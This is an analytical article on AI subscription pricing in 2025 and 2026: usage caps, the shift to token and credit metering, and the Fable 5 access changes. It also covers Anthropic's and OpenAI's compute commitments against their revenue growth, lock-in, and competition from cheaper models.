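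Anthropic later capped Fable use at half of a subscriber's weekly allowance. If a week's allowance covers 40 hours of work with Opus 4.8, double weighting reduces that to 20 hours with Fable 5, and the cap reduces it to 10. The subscriber can still use the other half of the allowance on other models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* now says that Fable uses up the limits faster but doesn't give a number.

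Weights mainly affect people who always choose the strongest model. They are also hard to check from outside, so customers can't tell whether a change corrects an error or cuts their allowance. In November 2026, OpenAI told Codex users that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, points out that subscribers now reach their limits sooner at the same price, and that OpenAI's email contained no figures.

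Providers can also send easy requests to a cheaper model. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra on the API, so if a provider's own costs have the same ratio, moving 80% of requests from Astra to Sol would cut its cost by 60%. Users who ask simple questions may notice no difference, but hard questions sent to the cheaper model by mistake get worse answers. Anthropic automatically sends many biology and cybersecurity requests to older Opus models, but it does this for safety rather than to save money.

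From December 2026, ChatGPT, the office agent Work and Codex share one allowance on OpenAI's Plus, Pro and Business plans, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*. OpenAI measures the allowance in tokens but doesn't count Instant chat, which gives quick answers, so users have a reason to pick this lighter option themselves. Before the change, subscribers who used up their Codex allowance still had a separate one for ChatGPT. People who use both heavily may lose from the merger, while those who only code could gain if the combined pool is larger, but OpenAI hasn't said how large it is. Subscribers who use it up have to wait, upgrade or buy credits, according to TrustList's *OpenAI puts ChatGPT and Codex on one shared allowance from December*.

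### From requests to tokens and credits

Coding tools changed their billing earlier than chatbots did. Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, used to limit subscribers to 500 requests. In mid-2025, it replaced this with limits on how much they could use in a given period. In the forum thread *I don't really get ULTRA Plan*, the company said most users would never notice the limits, but people who ran several tabs or background agents probably would, and it recommended the new $200 Ultra plan to them. Many subscribers cancelled, and Cursor's chief executive apologised publicly, as 张勇毅 recounts. Cursor continued to charge for computing. According to a reply in *Clarification on ultra limit*, another forum thread, Ultra includes $400 of model use plus a bonus.

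On April 2, 2026, OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, counting tokens in line with its API instead of counting messages. It then extended the system to all existing enterprise customers. Previously, requests to rename a variable or rebuild an entire program each counted as one message, although the rebuild could use thousands of times as many tokens. The new method favours people who make many small requests. The December allowance applies the same method to most of ChatGPT.

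Microsoft's GitHub went further with its coding assistant Copilot. It stopped accepting new individual subscribers on April 20, announced a week later that it would bill in "AI Credits", and completed the switch on June 1. The $10 Pro plan now comes with $10 of credits. If these credits buy tokens at API prices, they cover little more than one hour of the agent coding described earlier, which costs $8.40 an hour on GPT-6.2 Astra with caching. GitHub kept code completion, the short suggestions that appear as a programmer types, at a flat rate.

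With credits, a subscriber knows what each job costs, and the provider no longer loses money on heavy users. But a light user has much less protection in a busy month, because an unusually long job can exhaust the month's credits, whereas on the old plan it used some of the allowance that would otherwise have gone unused.

### Outside tools and automated use

Anthropic tried to limit agents by restricting the software that subscribers could connect to Claude. From April 4, 2026, subscriptions no longer covered OpenClaw and similar agents from other developers, so people using those agents had to pay by the token. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Cherny added that capacity was scarce and that Anthropic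 was prioritizing customers of its own products and its API.

The explanation is plausible because OpenClaw can work for hours without a person present. A provider can also design its own agent to reuse cached text, so an outside tool that reuses less of it could cost several times as much to serve for the same work. But a ban also keeps customers using Anthropic's own products, and Cherny's statement is consistent with that motive too.

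On April 21, Anthropic removed Claude Code from the features listed for the $20 Pro plan on its pricing page. After an outcry, it restored the listing within 24 hours, and Pro still includes Claude Code. Anthropic described the change as a test on about 2% of new sign-ups.

On May 14, Anthropic announced a less drastic plan than a ban, under which automated use would move to a separate monthly credit on June 15. According to Codersera's *Anthropic's June 15 Billing Change* (2026), this covered programs built with the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for making agents), commands that run Claude from a script, and third-party agents. Subscribers would get $20 of credit on Pro, $100 on Max and $200 on the largest plan. The credit would buy tokens at API prices, and unused credit would expire each month.

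The separate credit equalled the monthly fee, so the $200 plan came with a $200 credit. SemiAnalysis had measured that plan's ordinary allowance at about $8,000 a month. Someone who had used the entire allowance for automation could have run only a fortieth as much without paying extra. People who typed their requests into Claude Code would have lost nothing, and might have gained if the change freed up capacity.

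Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start. Its notice, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, says that the SDK, scripted commands and third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits". This suggests that either the April ban on outside tools covered only some of them or Anthropic had lifted it by June. The notice doesn't name OpenClaw.

In October, Anthropic introduced the monthly API credits for Max and Ultra, in the amounts it had planned in May. But they are in addition to the ordinary allowance, which still covers automated use. Pro subscribers, who would have received $20 under the May plan, get no API credit.

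### Fable 5's moving deadline

Fable 5 is the clearest case of a provider trying to take its best model out of flat-rate plans. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026 and included it in Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans until June 22, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). From June 23, subscribers would have to buy credits to use it, at the API price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic said it aimed to restore the model to subscriptions "when sufficient capacity allows us to do so", according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

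Some users suspected that the company wanted to push them toward paying by use. Others found that their allowance ran out quickly. One developer on the $100 plan reported that a single coding session used tokens worth almost as much as the monthly fee.

The first deadline for Fable 5 to leave subscriptions did not take effect. The model was suspended worldwide on June 12, three days after its release, according to claudefa.st's *Fable 5 usage credits*. The US government had restricted access from abroad on national security grounds, as Mehta (2026) explains in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*. The model returned around the start of July, and Anthropic announced that the model would leave subscriptions on July 8.

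Hours before that deadline, Anthropic extended access to July 12. Sharma (2026) attributes the extension to complaints from existing paying subscribers in *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff*. Anthropic then postponed the removal again to July 19. According to Collab365's *Anthropic extends free Claude Fable 5 access for paid plans* (2026), Anthropic also kept Claude Code's weekly limits 50% higher than usual until that date.

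From July 20, Fable 5 became a permanent part of Max and premium Team seats, with its use capped at half the weekly allowance. Pro subscribers and users on standard Team seats had to use credits for it, but received a one-time $100 credit. Sood (2026) reports in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* that Anthropic attributed the staggered rollout to unexpectedly high demand.

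At Fable 5's API prices, with caching, $100 would have paid for about eight hours of the coding example. Pro subscribers therefore ended up roughly where Anthropic had planned, but four weeks late and with modest compensation. The plan failed for the more expensive tiers. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the plan untenable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model.

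That is probably right, though spare capacity may have played a part. Anthropic had originally promised to restore the model when it had enough machines, and outsiders cannot see how many it had in July. But Anthropic moved the deadline twice in two weeks, once with only hours to go. Complaints and competitors' offers are more likely to explain such sudden changes, because new machines rarely arrive on such short notice.

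### Who gets the best models in December 2026

Fable 5.2 follows the terms settled in July. Max, Ultra and premium Team seats include it for up to half of the weekly allowance, as do premium seats on older Enterprise contracts that charge by the seat. Pro subscribers and users with standard seats need prepaid credits. Enterprise customers with usage-based billing pay API prices, and the free plan doesn't include the model. From the launch on November 9 until November 16, Anthropic let Pro and standard Team subscribers use it within their ordinary limits.

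OpenAI, by contrast, counts Codex requests to GPT-6.2 Astra against the allowance that comes with a ChatGPT plan, so subscribers don't have to buy credits before they can use it. From December, the plans with a shared allowance for Codex are Plus, Pro and Business. Available models can differ between accounts.

A Claude user with $20 to spend pays extra from the first request to Anthropic's strongest model. A ChatGPT user whose account offers Astra pays extra only after using up the allowance, though a few long jobs may exhaust it.

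### OpenAI cancels its own cut

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI emailed subscribers to its $200 plan to say it would halve their allowance for Work and Codex without changing the price. New subscribers already had the lower allowance. The cut was planned for October 30, according to Constantin. The day before it was due to take effect, OpenAI cancelled it and doubled the limits on its $100 and $500 plans. In *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, McNeal (2026) attributes the reversal to customers' complaints.

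Only some $200 subscribers got a larger Work and Codex allowance. 男子ハック's *OpenAI、ChatGPT ProのWorkとCodexの利用枠を2倍に。Pro 200の削減は撤回* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's release notes, reports that subscribers who still had the old allowance kept it and those on the lower one had theirs doubled, so everyone on the plan now has the same amount. Plus subscribers got no increase.

OpenAI also ended a volume discount this way. It used to advertise the $100 plan as five times Plus and the $200 plan as twenty times Plus, so paying twice as much bought four times the use. If the $100 plan still had five times Plus's allowance in October, doubling it raised it to ten times, and the $200 plan, at twenty times, now includes twice as much for twice the price. The planned cut to the $200 plan would have produced the same ratio, but OpenAI enlarged the $100 plan instead, which required more computing but was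 more welcome news.

Anthropic's plans have moved to the same ratio. In June, SemiAnalysis's figures implied that the $200 Claude plan offered four times as much use as the $100 plan. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* now lists a weekly allowance of ten times Pro's for the $200 plan and five times Pro's for the $100 plan. The renaming in October didn't change the weekly limits, so the ratio must have changed before then. That change attracted far less attention than the announced cuts, perhaps because Anthropic sells multiples of its smallest plan and few subscribers measure how much use that plan includes.

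The dates below are those on which each change took effect or was due to.

| Date | Change | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Cursor limits computing instead of requests | Took effect; cancellations and an apology followed |
| Summer 2025 | Weekly limits for Claude Code | Still in force |
| April 2, 2026 | Codex counts tokens instead of messages | Took effect; most of ChatGPT follows in December |
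| April 4 | Anthropic excludes OpenClaw and similar tools | Took effect; by June, third-party apps could draw on plans |
| April 21 | Claude Code leaves Pro's feature list | Reversed within a day |
| June 1 | Copilot switches to credits | Took effect |
| June 15 | Separate credit for automated Claude use | Paused; extra API credits since October |
| June 23 | Fable 5 leaves all Claude plans | Replaced in July: Max keeps it, Pro needs credits |
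| October 30 | OpenAI halves its $200 plan's allowance | Cancelled the day before |

Most of the changes that lasted either altered the unit used to measure usage or stopped people from running agents day and night. Anthropic and OpenAI withdrew or softened changes that took a familiar feature or a visible share of the allowance away from paying customers. Megalaa and colleagues report that pressure from OpenAI made Anthropic back down repeatedly, and the Fable episode fits that account. But OpenAI's own retreat shows that Anthropic also put pressure on OpenAI.

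### Lower prices and free resets

While providers tightened limits on agents, the price of basic access fell. In June 2026, Google cut its entry-level AI plan in the United States from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). It had lowered its top plan from $250 to $200 in May. PYMNTS links the price war to slower subscriber growth and more careful spending by businesses.

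Meta had offered its AI free and relied on advertising, but in May it began testing its first paid AI plans, at $7.99 to $19.99 a month. PYMNTS takes this as a sign that even Meta doubts advertising can pay for everything. The plans add another large company to the market for cheap flat-rate subscriptions, and Meta can afford to lose money on them for years.

These low prices are less risky than they look because a $4.99 plan attracts people who mostly chat, and their own time limits what they can cost. If serving such a subscriber costs $2 a month, Google keeps $2.99 instead of the $5.99 it would keep at $7.99, and it can make up the difference by attracting about twice as many subscribers. Halving the price of a plan for agents would be much riskier, because heavy users would be the first to sign up.

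Providers also give subscribers extra use by resetting their meters. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote*, the German version of its launch offer, a subscriber has used 80% of the weekly limit, 50% on Fable and 30% on other models, and a Fable reset brings the total back to 30%. Anthropic gave subscribers with Fable in their plan one to three of these resets, depending on how long they had been paying. Three resets restore up to one and a half weeks' allowance, equivalent to about $69 of an Ultra subscriber's fees.

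A reset helps the heaviest users and costs the provider nothing for subscribers who never come near a limit. It also doesn't commit the provider to anything, so ending resets is easier than cutting a permanent allowance. OpenAI used resets so often that they became a running joke. When it doubled its limits in October, its product executive Thibault Sottiaux said OpenAI had graduated from resetting limits to providing tokens, according to APPSO (2026), in *ChatGPT额度官宣翻倍，但免费重置可能要没了*. A day later, he commented under Anthropic's announcement that Anthropic had better declare a 28-day reset period.

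### Will metering replace flat plans?

张勇毅 argues that AI subscriptions are bound to disappear, even if companies keep charging a monthly fee. In this view, a subscription is meant to let customers use a service without worrying about what each use costs. Streaming services can offer this because nobody can watch films for more than 24 hours a day, but an agent's usage has no such limit. Raising the fee doesn't solve the problem, since it drives away light users and leaves the heavy ones. That leaves plans like Copilot's $10 one, which 张勇毅 compares to a prepaid card sold as a subscription. Flat fees for chat would survive, but the valuable work and most of the revenue would move to metered pricing.

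On a podcast, Nick Turley, then OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, similarly compared an unlimited AI plan to an unlimited electricity plan. Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst who told Morningstar that Anthropic would drop subscriptions, thinks the company will eventually charge for each completed task instead of for tokens.

Anthropic's later decisions contradicted parts of the essay 张勇毅 published on June 13. Two days after it appeared, Anthropic paused the separate credit for automated use, and in July it made Fable 5 a permanent part of Max. 张勇毅 also predicted that a stock market listing would end the subsidies, because public investors wouldn't accept losses on heavy users. But Anthropic dropped its five-hour cap for Ultra four days after it filed for its listing. Investors may have cared more about growth than about the margin on one plan, and that could change if growth slows.

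Other parts of the forecast have held up better. Copilot and Codex still charge for computing, and Claude Pro subscribers pay for Fable by the token. OpenAI's exemption for Instant chat matches the prediction almost exactly, since quick conversation is unmetered while longer work uses up tokens. Even the free version of ChatGPT allows unlimited text messages, so flat pricing for ordinary chat looks safe for now.

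The further a plan has moved toward metering, the less model use each dollar of the fee buys at API prices. Copilot Pro provides $1 of credits per dollar, and Cursor's Ultra plan provides about $2 of model use. In June, the $200 plans from Anthropic and OpenAI provided up to $40 and $70 per dollar, respectively. Part of the gap arises because Cursor has to buy much of its computing from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and may pay close to API prices unless it gets a large discount, while the labs pay only for the machines. Metering is therefore likely to spread first among companies that resell other firms' models, and their experience is a poor guide to what the labs will do.

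Little evidence so far supports the prediction that Anthropic will abolish subscriptions. Subscriptions still bring in about a fifth of its revenue, and in October the company added API credits and looser limits to its expensive plans. None of the changes in the table introduced a price per completed task. Such a price would require the provider and the customer to agree on when a task is complete, which is harder for a repaired program than for a translated page.

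Metering can also leave customers with much larger bills than they planned for, a weakness its advocates tend not to mention. Rolfes says Uber found its AI bill far too high, and 张勇毅 cites a report that the company spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. Bills can rise even when prices fall. At Vercel, a software company whose customers use Claude through its platform, the average price per token fell 13.6% in July 2026, but spending rose 37% because token use grew 59%. Customers who have had an unexpectedly large bill may well prefer a plan with a fixed fee and a hard limit, even if it buys fewer tokens per dollar.

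The rival forecast, that flat plans will last because they win customers, fits the past year fairly well. If the plans are marketing, a company should be most generous to customers who might persuade their employers to subscribe, and should back down when a competitor offers more. OpenAI doubled the limits for subscribers paying $100 or more but not for Plus. Anthropic kept Fable on Max and took it off Pro. Both choices favour programmers over casual users, even though the expensive plans are the most likely to lose money.

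But a company has reason to fund these allowances as marketing only while they bring in enough business. If it no longer needed to win programmers from its competitor, it could shrink the allowances while keeping the fee at $200. That hasn't happened yet because neither company has been far enough ahead to try it without losing customers.

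## Can revenue grow fast enough to pay for the computing that providers have ordered?

Anthropic's revenue can probably grow fast enough, as long as token prices don't collapse. The company expects to owe about $452 billion, mostly for computing, between October 2026 and the end of 2030. At its current ratio of revenue to computing cost, it would roughly break even over that period if revenue grew by about 10% a quarter. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026. But if token prices halved and customers used no more tokens, revenue wouldn't cover even the computing.

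OpenAI is further from earning enough to pay for the computing it has ordered. Its plan assumes that revenue will grow almost tenfold by 2030, and the company still expects to use up $278 billion of cash along the way.

### Bought years ahead, sold day by day

An AI company has to order computing long before it knows how much it will sell. Dario Amodei described the problem at a conference in December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If Anthropic orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. Amodei said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which means revenue has about a one-in-ten chance of coming in lower if those forecasts are accurate.

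Suppose a provider orders $100 million of computing for next year and expects $172 million in revenue. If customers use 40% less than expected, revenue falls to $103 million. The computing still costs $100 million, which leaves $3 million for everything else. If the provider could return the machines it didn't need, it would pay $60 million and have $43 million left.

In its largest contracts, Anthropic has agreed to minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) describes even longer contracts for power and dedicated data centres. Some run for 20 years, with payments that rise every year and no cap on the fuel costs that Anthropic has to cover. The builders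 need these terms because they borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay.

Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Kahn reports from the S-1 that many of their contracts let them reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, which is less than two months of sales at the third quarter's pace. It has been offering businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. These contracts make revenue more predictable, but the discounts reduce it.

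### Five totals for one company

News reports give very different figures for Anthropic's commitments because they count different things.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $276bn | Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $475bn | All large purchases of cloud computing |
| $630bn | Seven large contracts for cloud computing and leased equipment |
| $750bn–$800bn | Cloud computing plus leases of computing chips |
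| $901bn | All purchase and lease obligations, including those signed after September |

The first figure comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Kahn's $475 billion includes up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, although Anthropic can leave that arrangement early. Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel about $441 billion of the seven contracts, or 70% of their total value. The three cloud minimums make up most of this. The rest is close to the $161 billion of chip leases through Broadcom that Parekh lists, so it probably consists mainly of those leases.

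Kahn and Parekh both add chip leases to the cloud contracts. Kahn's total is up to $750 billion, and Parekh's is about $800 billion. The totals from $475 billion to $800 billion are based on the October version of the S-1. The $276 billion and $901 billion figures come from two amendments that Anthropic filed in November, after signing or changing more contracts.

The $901 billion figure is the most complete, but it is a poor guide to the near future. Only $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half of the total falls between 2031 and 2045. The figure also leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments that Anthropic doesn't count as commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

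Contracted revenue of $10.8 billion equals 2.3% of the cloud purchases and 1.2% of the full total.

### What OpenAI has signed

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders have to add up its contracts from suppliers' filings and announcements. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts the total at $730.4 billion. This unofficial total uses the contracts' face value and excludes data centre leases.

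| Customer | Supplier | Amount | Term | Can the customer leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | $300bn | Five years | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250bn | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $138bn | Eight years | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42bn | – | In part |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121bn | To 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
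| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110bn | To 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $45bn | To 2033 | Only for breach or undelivered capacity |
| Anthropic | SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

*Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026) gives the term of the Oracle contract, and *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* (鲍 and 张) gives the term of the Amazon contract. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the terms for SpaceXAI.

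If payments were spread evenly, the Oracle contract alone would cost OpenAI $60 billion a year, more than its annualized revenue of about $50 billion. The payments will start smaller because Oracle is still developing most of the capacity. Where exit terms are not disclosed, OpenAI could have an easy way out or none at all, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the $730 billion it has to pay.

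Anthropic's most expensive computing contract, with SpaceXAI, is the easiest to leave. It will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is running. Minimum payments under the three cloud contracts average about $34 billion a year combined. If demand fell in 2027, Anthropic could drop the SpaceXAI machines within months and avoid a large part of its bill. But SpaceXAI can end the contract on the same notice, perhaps when Anthropic needs the machines most.

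### How much revenue would Anthropic need?

Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to come due between October 2026 and December 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing and had a small operating loss, so this ratio is close to what it needs to break even. At the same ratio, it would need revenue of $183 billion a year to cover the average commitment, 2.7 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

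Anthropic would need about $777 billion in revenue over the whole period. It would reach that total if revenue grew by just over 10% every quarter, or about 48% a year. Quarterly revenue would then be around $90 billion by the end of 2030.

The average understates how hard the first year would be. To keep revenue at 1.72 times the $70.7 billion due for computing, Anthropic would need $122 billion in 12 months, so revenue would have to grow about 25% a quarter. At 10% a quarter, revenue would be only $87 billion. That would cover the computing but leave $16 billion for salaries, sales commissions and everything else, and Anthropic would probably have to use some of its savings.

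Now suppose token prices halve and customers buy the same number of tokens.

| Anthropic, yearly average to 2030 | Current prices | Half the price, same volume |
|---|---|---|
| Committed computing | $106bn | $106bn |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.72 | $0.86 |
| Revenue | $183bn | $91bn |
| Left after paying for computing | $77bn | -$15bn |

Anthropic would be $15 billion a year short before paying salaries and other costs. Those costs, excluding the donation programme, ran at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter. If they stayed at that level, the company would lose $38 billion a year, and its cash after the November share sale would last about six and a half years. If they grew in line with the number of tokens sold, the cash would last a little over three years.

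Lower prices usually bring more use. At Vercel, customers' spending rose in July even though the average price per token fell. Providers also keep finding ways to serve more tokens with the same machines. Because Anthropic's commitments are fixed, this efficiency gives it more tokens to sell but doesn't reduce its computing bill. If the price per token halves, customers have to use twice as many tokens for Anthropic to earn the same revenue.

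The calculation leaves out computing that Anthropic hasn't ordered yet. If $120 billion of the estimated payments outside the official total came due before 2031, the required growth would rise from about 10% to 12.5% a quarter. The calculation could also be too pessimistic, because it includes some contracts that Anthropic can leave.

### OpenAI's plan for 2030

OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to spend around $600 billion on computing by 2030. In July, the figure was $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A presentation from the same month gave $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The $856 billion figure also covers infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a broader definition. OpenAI could still reduce the planned spending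 that it hasn't signed contracts for.

The July presentation projects revenue of $350 billion in 2030, compared with roughly $36 billion in 2026. That would require growth of about 77% a year for four years. At that steady rate, revenue from 2026 through 2030 would total about $760 billion, nearly $100 billion less than the planned spending on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI also has to pay for staff, marketing and other expenses, which helps explain why it expects to use up so much cash.

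OpenAI's expected cash shortfall fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, even though its planned spending on computing rose. Stan attributes the drop to partners financing much of the construction. OpenAI pays them later, so companies like Oracle carry the debt until then.

### Where could $300 billion more come from?

To increase its revenue from about $50 billion a year to $350 billion, OpenAI can sell more to businesses, show more advertisements, persuade free users to pay, or raise prices.

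OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Sam Altman had once called the idea "unsettling" and a last resort (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). By August, advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year, or about 90 cents for each of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion free users. At $10 per user, OpenAI would have a large advertising business earning $11 billion a year, but that would pay for less than a fifth of its average yearly bill from Oracle.

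Only 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay. Doubling that share would add about $24 billion a year to OpenAI's revenue if every new subscriber chose the $20-a-month plan, but less than $10 billion if they all chose Go, which is $8 a month. People who have been content with free ChatGPT are more likely to choose Go.

Raising prices by $10 a month for all of the roughly 100 million current paying users would bring in an extra $12 billion a year if none of them cancelled. On the $20 plan, that 50% increase would raise revenue as long as fewer than a third of subscribers left. But competition has recently pushed consumer prices down, and ChatGPT at $30 would compete with Claude at $20 and a Google plan at $4.99.

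The more generous of these assumptions add up to about $47 billion a year, which would roughly double OpenAI's revenue. Businesses would have to supply the remaining $250 billion. They already provide more than half of revenue, or at least $25 billion a year at the current pace, so sales to them would have to grow about elevenfold.

Per-user subscriptions alone can't bring in enough revenue to pay for the computing that providers have ordered. OpenAI had more than 9 million paying business users in February, according to its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). At $25 a month each, they would bring in about $2.7 billion a year. Most of the growth would have to come from businesses that pay by use and give far more work to agents.

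Anthropic's experience shows that the number of large customers can grow quickly. In September 2025, 950 of its customers were spending more than $100,000 a year. A year later, there were 11,900, and about 250 of those spent more than $10 million, according to Rijo. The 11,900 spent an average of roughly $2.2 million each. If large customers continued to provide 74% of revenue, Anthropic would need about 60,000 of them at that average to reach $183 billion a year, or the existing 11,900 would have to spend about five times as much.

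Whether companies will do this depends on what they get for the money. A business that pays $2.2 million for work that would have cost $5 million has good reason to buy more, but one that gave its programmers unlimited tokens as an experiment may cut its budget after the first large bill. Both kinds of spending look the same in revenue figures.

### Will providers raise prices once customers are locked in?

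A common theory is that AI companies are selling cheaply now to make customers dependent and will raise prices later. If that worked, today's losses would be an investment. It can work only if changing suppliers takes customers a lot of money and effort.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on one model, and switching to a competitor would cost $200,000 in new tests, revised instructions and staff time. If the company expects to stay with the competitor for two years, its current provider can charge about $100,000 a year more than the competitor, a premium of about 10%, before switching saves money. For a company that spends $10 million a year and has the same switching cost, the premium is only 1%.

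A customer's switching costs rise with the number of its systems that use the model, but probably more slowly than its bill. An agent that repeats the same task ten times as often runs up a larger bill but takes no more work to adapt to another model. Lock-in is therefore likely to be weakest among the heaviest users, who provide most of Anthropic's revenue.

There is little direct evidence on how often businesses switch providers. Some of Anthropic's customers had moved to OpenAI by the autumn to save money, which suggests that switching is possible. Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year ago now spend, as a group, about nine times as much. They may be spending more because they can't leave or because they keep finding new uses.

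Prices are a better test, and so far they contradict the theory. In April 2026, Tangermann expected OpenAI and Anthropic to raise prices to cover their costs. By November, the strongest models from both companies cost a fifth less per token than the ones they replaced. Both companies also tried to reduce what their $200 plans included but gave way when subscribers complained, which they wouldn't have needed to do if their customers were captive.

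Claude Pro is an exception, because its subscribers now pay extra for Anthropic's strongest model. Lock-in is an unlikely explanation, since they can get OpenAI's strongest model in a plan at the same price. More likely, Anthropic decided that including its strongest model in a $20 plan wasn't a good use of scarce computing.

The theory may describe the future better than the present, because an agent that has access to a company's files, follows its procedures and remembers earlier work is harder to replace than a model that answers single questions. Multi-year contracts also stop customers from leaving, though customers usually get a discount for signing them. Even a provider whose customers depended on it would have trouble attracting new ones at the higher price while Google could afford to charge less.

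### Cheaper competitors

High margins encourage competitors to cut prices. If Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of API sales after paying for inference, a rival with the same costs could charge half as much and still keep 70% of its revenue. Parekh expects OpenAI to use the margins in Anthropic's S-1 to guide its pricing. OpenAI had already cut the prices of its newest models to win business customers. So there is a realistic risk that prices will halve for at least some of Anthropic's products.

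Nolan reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Without the $600 million lost to lower prices and discounts, growth would have been about 52%, so prices explain only a small part of the slowdown. It is also harder for a company to keep growing by the same percentage as it gets larger.

Chinese companies add low-priced competition with open-weight models, which any cloud company can host and sell. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American firms that use these models. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). The firms chose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work.

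The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such rules would protect part of the market for OpenAI and Anthropic. The chairs also warn that removing the models later would take years. If they are right, switching is harder than the price cuts suggest, and early discounts could pay off. But in that case Chinese developers and the companies that host their models would benefit too. A customer who hosts an open-weight model also doesn't have to accept a later price rise from its developer.

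Open-weight models can reduce frontier providers' revenue even if they take over only the simpler work. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a frontier model and moves the simplest $500,000 worth of that work to an open model at a fifth of the price. Its total spending falls to $600,000, and the frontier provider loses half of its sales to that company.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

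Several of the companies that sell computing to OpenAI and Anthropic also invest in them. In February 2026, Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI and Nvidia invested $30 billion, as part of a $110 billion funding round. OpenAI announced computing deals with both companies at the same time. Amazon's investment equals 36% of the $138 billion that OpenAI has agreed to spend with Amazon over eight years.

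Anthropic has similar arrangements. Zinner reports from the S-1 that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March agreement and offered up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought $5 billion and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps that depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes on. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and provides a credit line for paying the rent.

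Critics call it circular financing when a supplier invests in its own customer. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it renting the cloud company's machines. The cloud company reports $5 billion of revenue. If running the machines costs $3 billion, the cloud company has in effect paid $3 billion for shares priced at $5 billion. That is a good deal if the shares keep their value. But if the AI company never earns enough from outside customers, the shares and its future orders lose their value at the same time.

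The criticism applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. By Zitron's figures, OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft alone exceeded its revenue in 2025, so investors had to cover part of the bill. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was well above its computing costs. Some of that revenue comes from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which use Claude in their own products, but Anthropic no longer needs investors to pay for the machines it uses today, though it may need them to pay for those it has ordered.

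Oracle carries much of the risk in OpenAI's case. It had an order backlog of $638 billion, according to 鲍 and 张, and OpenAI's contract would account for almost half. Oracle has to build the data centres before OpenAI pays to use them, and its capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $23.7 billion in a single quarter. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports that Oracle sold shares and bonds in November and now says it has all the money it needs to deliver. This removes one reason the project could fail, but Oracle still depends on OpenAI's payments.

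### The sceptics' numbers and the optimists' record

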